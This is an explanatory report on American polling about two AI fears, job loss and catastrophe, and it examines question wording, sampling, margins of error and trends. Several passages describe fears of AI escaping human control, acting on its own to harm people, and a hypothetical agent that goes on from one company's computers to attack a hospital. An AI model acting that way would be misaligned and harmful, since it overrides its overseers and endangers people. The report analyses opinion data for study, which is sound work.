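# Public fear of AI job loss compared with public fear of AI catastrophe

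## The two fears and the surveys that measure them

Public fears about artificial intelligence (AI) range from fake news to the electricity that data centers use. Pollsters repeatedly ask about two of them: that AI will take people's jobs, and that it could escape human control or end humanity. Most of the polling comes from the United States.

When pollsters ask about each fear alone, large majorities of Americans voice both. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. Its September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. But when Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, showed nearly 52,000 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, job loss ranked first at 64%, well ahead of AI "going rogue."

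These figures can all be right because people were answering different questions. Comparing the two fears mostly means identifying which question produced each figure.

### What each fear is about

Job worry means concern that AI will reduce or worsen paid work for oneself, one's household or the country. Personal job worry is concern about one's own job only. The distinction matters because many people can imagine AI eliminating call center jobs across the country while feeling that their own jobs are safe.

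Catastrophe fear is concern that AI could kill very many people, permanently escape human control or end humanity. People who hold it may fear loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own against human wishes and nobody can stop them, or misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to harm others. Fear of misuse counts only when the feared harm is enormous, so worry about AI-written scam emails is excluded.

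Survey questions don't always fit these categories. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Some of those people were surely thinking of extinction, but someone picturing a delivery robot running a person over could give the same answer. The question measures fear of AI acting alone, which only partly overlaps with fear of catastrophe.

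The two fears also concern very different harms. Someone who loses a job loses income and perhaps a trade that took decades to learn, but benefits, retraining or a new job can make up for some of that loss, while nothing can make up for extinction. Job loss also affects some people before others and may never affect some, such as the retired, so it makes sense for people to ask whether it will happen to them. Extinction would kill everyone, so no one has reason to feel more at risk than anyone else.

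The two fears also differ in timing. A worker can picture losing a job next year, but catastrophe has no obvious date, and pollsters seldom supply one. Quinnipiac, for example, asked about "future AI systems" without specifying when.

Finally, the two fears differ in whether they have a precedent. Anthropic noted that the most common fears on its list were near-term and concrete, and that each had a precedent in some earlier technology, as job loss has in automation. Catastrophe has no such precedent, and people tend to borrow one from the movies. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, for the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His first concern was jobs, including his own. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24 ..." he said, and he named the interstate they would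 run on. He also talked about robots that kill everybody, and there he was describing *Terminator*.

Job worry may rank first because job loss is nearer and more familiar than the other harms, but a list of percentages can't establish this, since the harms differ in many other ways too. AI catastrophe may also be starting to seem less remote. Ortutay and Sanders described the risk of AI evading human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, and Quinnipiac's September poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents.

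### Worry, likelihood and salience

Surveys about the same threat can measure different things. One of these is worry, which is a feeling. Gallup, for example, asks workers whether they worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% do, up seven points in a year.

Perceived likelihood is a belief about what will happen, regardless of how one feels about it. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent said fewer, 5% said more, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. A retired person with a good pension could answer "fewer" without being worried.

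Gallup asked workers about their own jobs and about technology in general, while Pew asked all adults about jobs across the country and about AI. One question measured a feeling and the other a belief, but that difference alone can't be assumed to explain the gap between 27% and 71%. The two numbers don't show how much each difference contributes.

Salience is how highly a person ranks an issue among the problems they think important. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name their top issues and counting how many choose AI. The online magazine *The Argument* did this in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of the 27% who said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, nearly all left it out of their top two.

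The result shows that people can believe in an AI disaster without making it a political priority. It doesn't show that they don't care, because voters could choose only two issues, and someone who chose the cost of living and health care may still be frightened of AI.

The distinction between worry and likelihood also partly explains how 73% of adults can be concerned about human survival when only 27% of voters think extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in fifty has good reason to be concerned but would still say extinction probably won't happen. The two opening Quinnipiac numbers have the same mismatch, because the jobs question was about likelihood and the survival question was about concern.

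Academic researchers also use these terms loosely. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found overlapping use of the words "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust". They argue that these words mean different things. For instance, a perception is an interpretation of what AI does in society, an attitude is an evaluation of it, and acceptance is a willingness to use it. By these definitions, perceived likelihood is closest to a perception and worry is closest to an attitude. Someone can think harm from AI is likely, or worry about it, and still use AI.

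### How the surveys work

Nearly 60% of the studies in that review were surveys, and 28.3% covered the United States, far more than any other country. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of task. Anyone who studies fear of AI catastrophe therefore has to rely heavily on commercial and media polls and understand how pollsters make them.

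The first thing to check is where the respondents came from. For a probability sample, researchers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who have signed up with a polling firm, which fills quotas to get roughly the right numbers of women, older people, graduates and other groups. Anthropic's survey used the opt-in panel of YouGov, a British polling firm, and represents only people who are online. Leaving out people who are offline is a problem for a survey about AI. Pew, which uses a probability panel, used to give tablets and data plans to members without home internet, and now interviews some people by telephone.

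No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight it by counting some answers as more than one person and others as less. Suppose that graduates make up 60% of a sample but 35% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 60% of everyone else worry about jobs. The raw result is 66%, and weighting graduates down to 35% lowers it to 63.5%. Pollsters can only weight by traits they have measured. CBS News (2026) weighted its May survey of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote, which is a fairly standard set. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, those weights won't correct for the difference.

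The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For an answer near 50% in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

If pollsters drew the sample again and again, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in September 2026. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of ±2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports ±2.9 because the sample design and weighting reduce precision. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

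Margins of error are larger for subgroups. In the same poll they were ±4.3 points for Democrats (1,066 people), ±4.7 for Republicans (669) and ±6.6 for independents and others (405). The margin for the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is about ±6.4 for Democrats and Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, a 22-point gap that is well outside that margin. A five-point gap between the parties would be within it. The same calculation applies to two separate polls. If both have margins of ±2.9, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance.

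Margins of error cover only chance error. Anthropic's national margin is only ±0.6 points, but a huge sample of volunteers can produce a small margin around a wrong estimate. The margin also excludes errors caused by the wording of the question or the order of the answers. Pollsters guard against order effects by varying the order between respondents. Pew, for example, showed "more jobs" first to some respondents and "fewer jobs" first to others.

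The results also depend on which answers count as concern. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Anthropic counted everyone from "somewhat worried" upward as worried. Reporting only the top answer for one fear and both answers for the other can change which fear ranks higher.

### Rating and ranking

The choice of format probably does more than anything else to confuse comparisons of the two fears. A rating question has people judge each concern separately, so that they can call all of them serious, and they often do. When YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Forty-one percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. AP-NORC's respondents likewise had no need to choose. About eight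 in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a similar share for protecting workers. (Those are views about policy, and people can hold them without being afraid.)

Ratings still allow a comparison if the same people rate both fears on the same scale, since any quirk of the sample then affects both numbers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, which the news site GovTech summarized, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 58% feared that it could risk the future of humankind. An even larger share, 77%, worried about AI's effect on politics.

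A ranking question makes people choose between concerns. Anthropic used both formats in one survey, asking respondents to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 but to rate each fear separately. Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. Job loss came first among the fears because more people had at least some worry about it, and no respondent had to say that it mattered most. Someone who is mildly uneasy about job loss and terrified of extinction counts equally toward both totals.

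Ranking questions avoid that problem, but they show only which concern a person puts first, not how strong it is. Someone who is calm about everything still has to pick something, and can give the same answer as someone who is frightened of everything.

Change over time is even harder to measure, because pollsters must ask the same question in the same words year after year. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) found that such series are rare and pointed to two that YouGov updates twice a year. In one, which goes back to January 2021, YouGov asks working adults how worried they are that their own work could be automated. In the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The first question is a fair measure of personal job worry, but the second measures what people believe machines will be able to do, and someone who looks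 forward to that would also answer yes.

### The order of work

It helps to compare the two fears in five steps. The first is to count how many people hold each fear, noting how the question was worded. The second is to rank the fears against each other and against the other harms of AI, preferably with questions that force a choice. The third is to compare both with ordinary public problems such as prices and health care, because a fear can rank first among AI harms and still rank near the bottom of a voter's concerns. The fourth is to test whether the two fears are separate by checking whether the same people report both. They could be one general unease about AI that people express as "jobs" or "extinction" depending on the question. Identifying who holds each fear comes last, because if the two are one attitude, separate profiles would describe the same people twice.

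## Counting those who worry about jobs

The share of Americans who worry about AI and jobs depends mostly on whose jobs pollsters ask about. In 2026, seven or eight in ten expected fewer jobs nationwide. About half worried about a job in their own household, and just under a third of workers worried about their own job.

### The country, the household and one's own job

Questions about the whole country produce the highest figures. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, 79% expected the same over ten years. Pew's figure is probably lower, despite the longer period, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 14% chose it. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs. The Quinnipiac University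 Poll set no time limit and found that 70% expected fewer jobs. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found in October that 83% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

Fewer people report worry when the question is about their own household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) described a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not worry at all, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. YouGov (2026) got similar results in May when it asked about jobs people rely on. Among those with family incomes under $50,000, 56% worried that AI would replace such jobs, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. That wording is rather loose, since people may rely on a spouse's job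 for income or on a pharmacist's job for a service.

The figure drops again when workers are asked about their own jobs. Quinnipiac asked employed people how concerned they were "that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete." Ten percent were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned, while 48% were not concerned at all. Gallup asks whether workers are worried about various things happening to them "personally, in the near future," including their job becoming obsolete because of technology (full wording in Gallup 2023). This covers technology in general, so a cashier worried about self-checkout machines would count. In Gallup (2026), 27% of 507 workers interviewed by telephone in August were worried about this. That is only three points below Quinnipiac's combined 30%, although Gallup allowed only "worried" or "not worried" and Quinnipiac allowed four answers.

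| Whose jobs | Pollster | Question | Who answered, in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | Pew Research Center | Will AI lead to more or fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years? | 3,488 adults, June 22–28 | 71% fewer |
| The country's | Gallup, with Bentley University | Will AI reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years? | Adults | 79% yes |
| The country's | Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI decrease or increase job opportunities, or make little difference? | 1,397 adults, March 19–23 | 70% decrease |
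| The household's | Reuters, with Ipsos | Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | 4,531 adults, June 3–8 | 53% worried |
| One's own | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete? | 800 employed adults, March 19–23 | 30% concerned |
| One's own | Gallup | Are you worried that technology will make your job obsolete in the near future? | 507 employed adults, August 3–24 | 27% worried |

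### Why the national figure is so much higher

Quinnipiac's poll is the best place to look for an explanation because its workers answered both questions in the same interview. Retired people and students, who answered only the question about the country, did not inflate the 70%, since 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer job opportunities. Only 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs, so at least 39% of white-collar workers expected AI to cut jobs but were not concerned about theirs.

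People can, without contradiction, expect fewer jobs overall and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. And Gallup asks workers about the near future, while Pew asks about the next 20 years, by which time a 55-year-old will probably have retired. All this explains some of the gap, but it's hard to say how much because none of these pollsters asked how many jobs would be lost.

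*Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reported that 71% of respondents to an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned about permanent job losses. In other polls that year, the share who forecast job losses ranged from 56% (Quinnipiac) to 73% (Gallup). Because worry about the country's jobs was about as common as forecasts of losses, comparing a forecast with a feeling may contribute to the gap but probably isn't the main reason for it.

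Workers' forecasts for their own jobs are also low. Makridis reported in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that about 19% of workers in early 2026 thought technology was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. That is lower than the share who worry about it. Asking for a forecast instead of asking about worry therefore changes the result by about 15 points at most, while asking about one's own job instead of the country changes it by 40 or more. These polls differ in date and wording, but that probably doesn't explain a 40-point difference.

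Some people expect job losses without much alarm. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 52% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 71% expected fewer jobs, at least 19% expected fewer jobs without being more concerned than excited. But only 9% were more excited than concerned, so many of that 19% must have been equally concerned and excited rather than indifferent.

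The usual psychological explanation is optimism about oneself. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seemed readier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it. The Elon survey seems to support this. Half of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to changes in their current jobs, while 52% of all adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. But workers can adapt their skills and still have no say in whether their company keeps their department, and only 40% were highly confident about their control over their own career paths. Those workers could also be entirely different people from the 52% of adults who expected most workers to have little control.

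Two other results count against optimism as the main explanation. Makridis found more fear of displacement in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, so workers seem to judge their own situations with some accuracy. The 19% figure is also not optimistic, since technology would eliminate nearly one job in five by 2031 if all those workers were right. Workers could still be underestimating the danger, but researchers won't know until they can compare the forecasts with what happened.

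Concern for other people probably explains more. If workers have a 30% chance of worrying about any given job, independently of the others, then in a household with two jobs the chance of worrying about at least one is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is close to the Reuters/Ipsos figure. But many households have one earner or none, so the national figure would be lower by this calculation. People may therefore worry more about a spouse's or child's job than about their own, although the two pollsters' questions differ too much to be sure.

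People also appear to worry about strangers' job prospects. In a Pew survey of 5,062 adults from early October, 48% were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, up from 27% in July 2022 (Brown and Rothschild, 2026, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*). Pew's question didn't mention AI, so the rise has other causes too.

News about layoffs could widen the gap, because people hear about cuts at companies where they don't work. The June Reuters/Ipsos poll followed a series of layoffs, including at the software firm Intuit, which was cutting 17% of its staff as it focused on AI and other priorities. Few workers have seen anything like that themselves. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reported that only 1% of laid-off workers in a Gallup study gave AI or automation as the reason. The true share could be higher, since Gallup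 cautioned, according to the trade publication HR Dive, that AI may have influenced cuts that employers explained in other ways. Still, in early 2026 only 21% of workers said their employer was reducing staff, while 34% said it was expanding.

This year's layoffs can't have created the gap, because it already existed in April 2025. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 56% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, while 21% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. The layoffs may have helped push both figures up since then.

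The state of the labor market is a simpler explanation. Brown and Rothschild noted that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s, but that hiring was weak. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, Americans put their chances of finding another job within three months of losing one at 46%, close to a record low. So workers are mostly keeping their jobs, but new ones are hard to find. A worker who notices both has good reason to feel safe at work but gloomy about the country.

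### What people would lose besides pay

The Elon survey had the most direct questions about losses other than income. Sixty-five percent of adults agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of work. Someone could agree with that without expecting AI to make work less meaningful, but many do seem to expect it, since 62% thought most available jobs would be dull and unfulfilling. Among workers, 70% said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, 64% to their identity, and 81% to their role in the family. So replacing lost wages might not fully reassure people.

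Work can also get worse for people who keep their jobs. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,533 people in June to choose between two views of AI in the workplace. Sixty-seven percent chose the view that it would make the worker experience worse, by eliminating jobs and putting workers under more pressure to produce, and 30% chose the view that it would free people from repetitive tasks and help them do more challenging ones. The negative answer combined job losses with pressure, so the survey can't show how many people chose it because of the pressure.

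Workers also fear that their skills will lose value. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026) described a survey by The Harris Poll and ETS, a testing company, in which 58% of workers feared becoming obsolete because they lacked needed skills. That is about twice the share who fear that AI or technology will make their job obsolete. The difference makes some sense, since a worker's skills can become outdated even if the job still exists. But the 58% doesn't measure fear of AI in particular, and ETS has a commercial interest in the subject.

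People's skills can also lose value because customers accept worse work. Reuters interviewed Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had lost her job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had a role. She complained that people cared less and less about the quality of the work.

Questions about a person's own job leave out anyone who doesn't have one yet, including people trying to start a career. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about losing them to AI. For a 22-year-old, the bigger danger may be not finding a first job. When former Google CEO Eric Schmidt discussed AI at a University of Arizona graduation in May, students booed. Many of them presumably had no career to lose yet, so the 27% and 30% figures can't include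 their worry.

### Whether job worry is rising

Five questions about AI or technology and jobs have a 2026 result and at least one earlier result with the same question wording, so they can show a trend.

| Question | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer U.S. jobs in 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | – | 71% |
| Fewer U.S. jobs in ten years (Gallup, with Bentley University) | 75% | 73% | 79% |
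| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 56% | 70% |
| AI may make own job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% (2023) | 21% | 30% |
| Technology will make own job obsolete (Gallup; Saad) | 22% (2023) | 20% | 27% |

All five rose, but some of the increases are better supported than others. Pew's seven-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 2026 margin of error was only ±1.8 points. The Bentley-Gallup rise is six points measured from 2025, but only four measured from the earlier surveys.

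The own-job questions have smaller samples. Gallup gives a maximum margin of ±6 points for workers, which applies to answers near 50%. For answers of 20% and 27%, the margin is about ±5, so the margin for the change between them is about ±7, assuming the 2025 sample was about the same size. Gallup's seven-point rise is therefore at the edge of what chance could produce. Quinnipiac's nine-point rise on its own-job question is well beyond the margin for that change, which is about ±5 by the same method. The three-point dip from 2023 to 2025 shown by Quinnipiac University (2026) could easily be chance. Both pollsters found a rise in separate samples, so workers' worry about their own jobs very probably grew after spring 2025.

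According to the news site LatestLY, Gallup found in a separate series that 18% of workers in February 2026 thought technology was likely to eliminate their jobs within five years, up from 15% in 2025.

In Gallup's earlier surveys, the share of workers who worried about technology making their jobs obsolete was 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019 and 15% in 2021, then rose to 22% in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2017 result isn't comparable because Gallup asked about jobs becoming "obsolete or unnecessary" that year. Gallup asks about layoffs in the same list. The current 27% who worry about technology is about the same as the share who worried about layoffs in the summer of 2020, during the pandemic (27%), and from 2009 to 2013, after the financial crisis (26% to 31%).

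YouGov's twice-yearly tracker could help date the changes more precisely. It had 11 waves up to January 2026, the first almost two years before ChatGPT. Its question, recorded in full by Our World in Data, is about whether a person's "type of work could be automated within your lifetime." A lifetime is much longer than Gallup's near future, and a type of work is broader than a job. A 60-year-old accountant could be very worried that accountancy will be automated but not at all worried about losing their own job before they retire. The tracker's level therefore isn't comparable with Gallup's 27% or Quinnipiac's 30%, but its direction is. Its January 2026 wave came before both of those polls.

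### Forecasts called fears, and the wrong base

Pollsters often describe a forecast as a fear. The title of McClain and Park's article says young adults are "concerned it will take jobs," but Pew asked only whether there would be more jobs or fewer. Gallup likewise put its 79% under a heading about rising concern. This may not distort results about jobs in the country as a whole much, because worrying about losses and forecasting them are about equally common. It would matter more for people's own jobs, where treating Makridis's 19% as a count of worried workers would miss about a third of them.

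The other common error is to report a share of workers as a share of everyone. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) gave the answer as 30%, from Quinnipiac's poll. But Quinnipiac asked only employed people, who were 63% of the adults it polled, so the share of all American adults is 0.30 × 0.63, or about 19%. Quinnipiac made the same error in its press release, which described the 69% of workers who were not concerned as nearly seven in ten "Americans." Its trend table gives the employed share as 67%, which must be a misprint, since 37% said they were not employed.

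Including people without jobs lowers the share who worry about AI taking their job. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) reports that 23% of 1,000 adults were concerned about this happening that year, but 28% had answered that they did not work. Without them, the share is 32%, close to Quinnipiac's 30%. Most of the seven-point difference between Verasight's January figure and Quinnipiac's March figure therefore comes from who was counted, rather than from a rise in worry.

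Sometimes a reporter's wording changes the group a poll seems to cover. Davis described the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll as a poll of workers, but its 4,446 respondents were adults in general. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) went further, reporting in June that about 70% of Americans were concerned that AI could replace "their jobs." The respondents were 2,585 registered voters, and the share was 72% among those aged 65 and older, many of whom have presumably retired. The article's chart is titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers," and its text once mentions the jobs of others in the community. Voters were probably thinking about jobs in general, so the 70% belongs with the national figures.

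## Counting those who fear an AI catastrophe

The share of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe ranges from 4% to 73%, depending on the question. The two figures are more than three years apart, but wording probably explains far more of the difference than time does, since results ranged from 4% to 46% in April 2023 alone.

### Concern about a possibility

The 73% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." This wording makes it easy to express concern, because it sets no time limit, covers any danger that isn't impossible, and includes threats that people would survive. The 25% who said they weren't concerned must either find the danger far-fetched or not mind it.

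The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of strong fear. But most respondents didn't want AI companies to stop work. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% of people chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% chose slowing down. The same month, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who felt sure that AI would kill them would presumably want more than a slowdown, although some may doubt that anyone can stop AI development.

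Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

One person may use "moderate" for a 5% chance and another for 50%. People with no firm view may also choose it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and noted that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, including 37% in a recent Pew survey.

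Some reporters described these estimates as fear, as others had done with forecasts of job losses. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently refers to the same poll, and Landymore's title describes most of the country as terrified. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is closer to what people said.

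YouGov asks people to rate their concern about a narrower outcome, "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race." Someone who expects a terrible disaster with survivors could truthfully answer "not concerned." In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of 1,112 adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned, but only 16% were very concerned.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, pointed out that people answering YouGov's question could be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. It therefore asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. When YouGov (2023) asked about the end of the human race that same month, 46% said they were concerned.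 A good many people must therefore have been concerned about extinction when a pollster asked, while worrying little about AI in daily life. The public has heard much more about AI since then, and the share who worry daily may well be higher now.

### Likelihood, with and without a date

Asking how likely extinction is removes some of that ambiguity, but the answers then depend on the deadline. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, with no time limit. From a survey that month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The same people answered both of those questions, so the deadline explains the difference. It may not explain the whole gap between 22% and YouGov's 44%, because the two pollsters used different answer scales. In The Argument's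 2026 poll of registered voters, about a quarter thought extinction by AI likely, which is closer to 22% than to 44%.

Some people will call almost any frightening event likely. In the same YouGov survey, 25% thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to end humanity, 62% thought so of an act of God and 70% of nuclear weapons. One person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on the list. Anyone who quotes the 44% for AI should know that the figure for aliens was more than half as large, though subtracting one from the other would not give the share of people whose fear is real.

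Pollsters can also ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is. In an earlier American survey that Rethink Priorities described, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was only about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that half of respondents gave a chance of about 15% or more.

Someone at that median would probably tell Quinnipiac they were concerned, might tell Politico the chance was moderate, and would tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

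### AI beside nuclear war

The figures are lowest when surveys list AI alongside other possible causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes from a list. Nuclear war came first at 55%, followed by climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26% and a meteor or asteroid at 22%. Robots or AI were chosen by 16%, about the same as a volcano or tsunami.

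Two months earlier, 43% had told the same pollster that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Fear can't plausibly have dropped by 27 points over the summer. The two questions measure different things. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but thinks three other threats are more dangerous would count toward the 43% but not the 16%.

A list also reminds people of threats they might not have thought of. Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking 1,452 British adults, between July 31 and August 2, 2024, to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years." An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI.

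The number of choices can't explain why a larger share of people picked AI from YouGov's list than named it unprompted to Rethink Priorities. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three causes, whereas YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average, which should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the second explanation is right, the 9% was too low even in 2024, and it may be further off now that company leaders talk openly about extinction.

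The lowest figure comes from a question that asked for a single cause. In Rethink Priorities' American survey of April 2023, an estimated 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic, which put AI last of the five specific causes. Both Rethink Priorities surveys are too old to estimate current opinion, but they show how much the format of a question can change the result.

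| What people had to judge | Pollster | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | U.S. adults, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, as reported by Landymore | Over 2,000 U.S. adults, September 2026 | About two-thirds at least "moderate" |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 1,112 U.S. adult citizens, June 27–30, 2025 | 43% concerned |
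| Likelihood of extinction by AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 U.S. adults, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | YouGov | 1,128 U.S. adult citizens, August 14–16, 2025 | 16% chose AI |
| Three likeliest causes of extinction, with no list | Rethink Priorities | 1,452 British adults, July 31–August 2, 2024 | 9% named AI |
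| Single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 U.S. adults, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |

Of these, the concern questions are the closest match for questions about job worry, which also ask about one threat at a time. The questions about likely causes of extinction have no real equivalent for jobs. The 16% comes from weighing AI against other possible causes, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly 70% who expect AI to reduce jobs, which is a prediction about AI alone.

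### Loss of control and misuse

People can fear that AI threatens human survival without expecting it to turn against humans on its own. In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

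Most of the people behind the 73% were not chiefly afraid of loss of control. Even if everyone who chose agents was also concerned about human survival, they would account for only 33 of the 73 points. The other 40 would have to come from people who chose misuse or neither.

But Quinnipiac's 33% understates how many people fear loss of control. CBS News found in the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are consistent because CBS News let people report several worries, while Quinnipiac made them choose one. Someone who is very afraid of rogue agents, but slightly more afraid of what a dictator could do with AI, would be counted in CBS News' majority but not in Quinnipiac's 33%.

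The 52% probably includes some people who weren't thinking of a catastrophe. Quinnipiac set no minimum size for "harm to humanity", which could mean an engineered virus but also mass surveillance or widespread scams. Such people are perhaps less common among those who chose agents than among those who chose misuse, since stories about runaway AI tend to end in disaster for everyone.

Misuse unsurprisingly came first. People have long turned powerful technologies against each other, so they can easily imagine the same happening with AI. The two dangers are also harder to separate than the question implies. If a criminal tells an agent to break into one company's computers and the agent goes on to attack a hospital, a respondent could reasonably blame either the criminal or the agent.

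### The warnings of September 2026

The September polls came out amid alarming news from the AI industry. Landymore wrote that an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. In its release, Quinnipiac also mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents and a debate over safety and economic advantage as the United States and China race to develop AI.

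Warnings from the people who build AI may persuade more people than warnings from its critics. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were talking about the danger as a marketing stunt. The rest didn't necessarily believe the warnings, since some may have had no view.

General attitudes to AI, the baseline for judging whether the warnings changed opinion, were steady until the summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, one from February and March and the other from June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years was 42% in the first and 39% in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most respondents took part in both surveys, which makes real change easier to detect, and the center did detect a 12-point rise in opposition to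 new data centers nearby.

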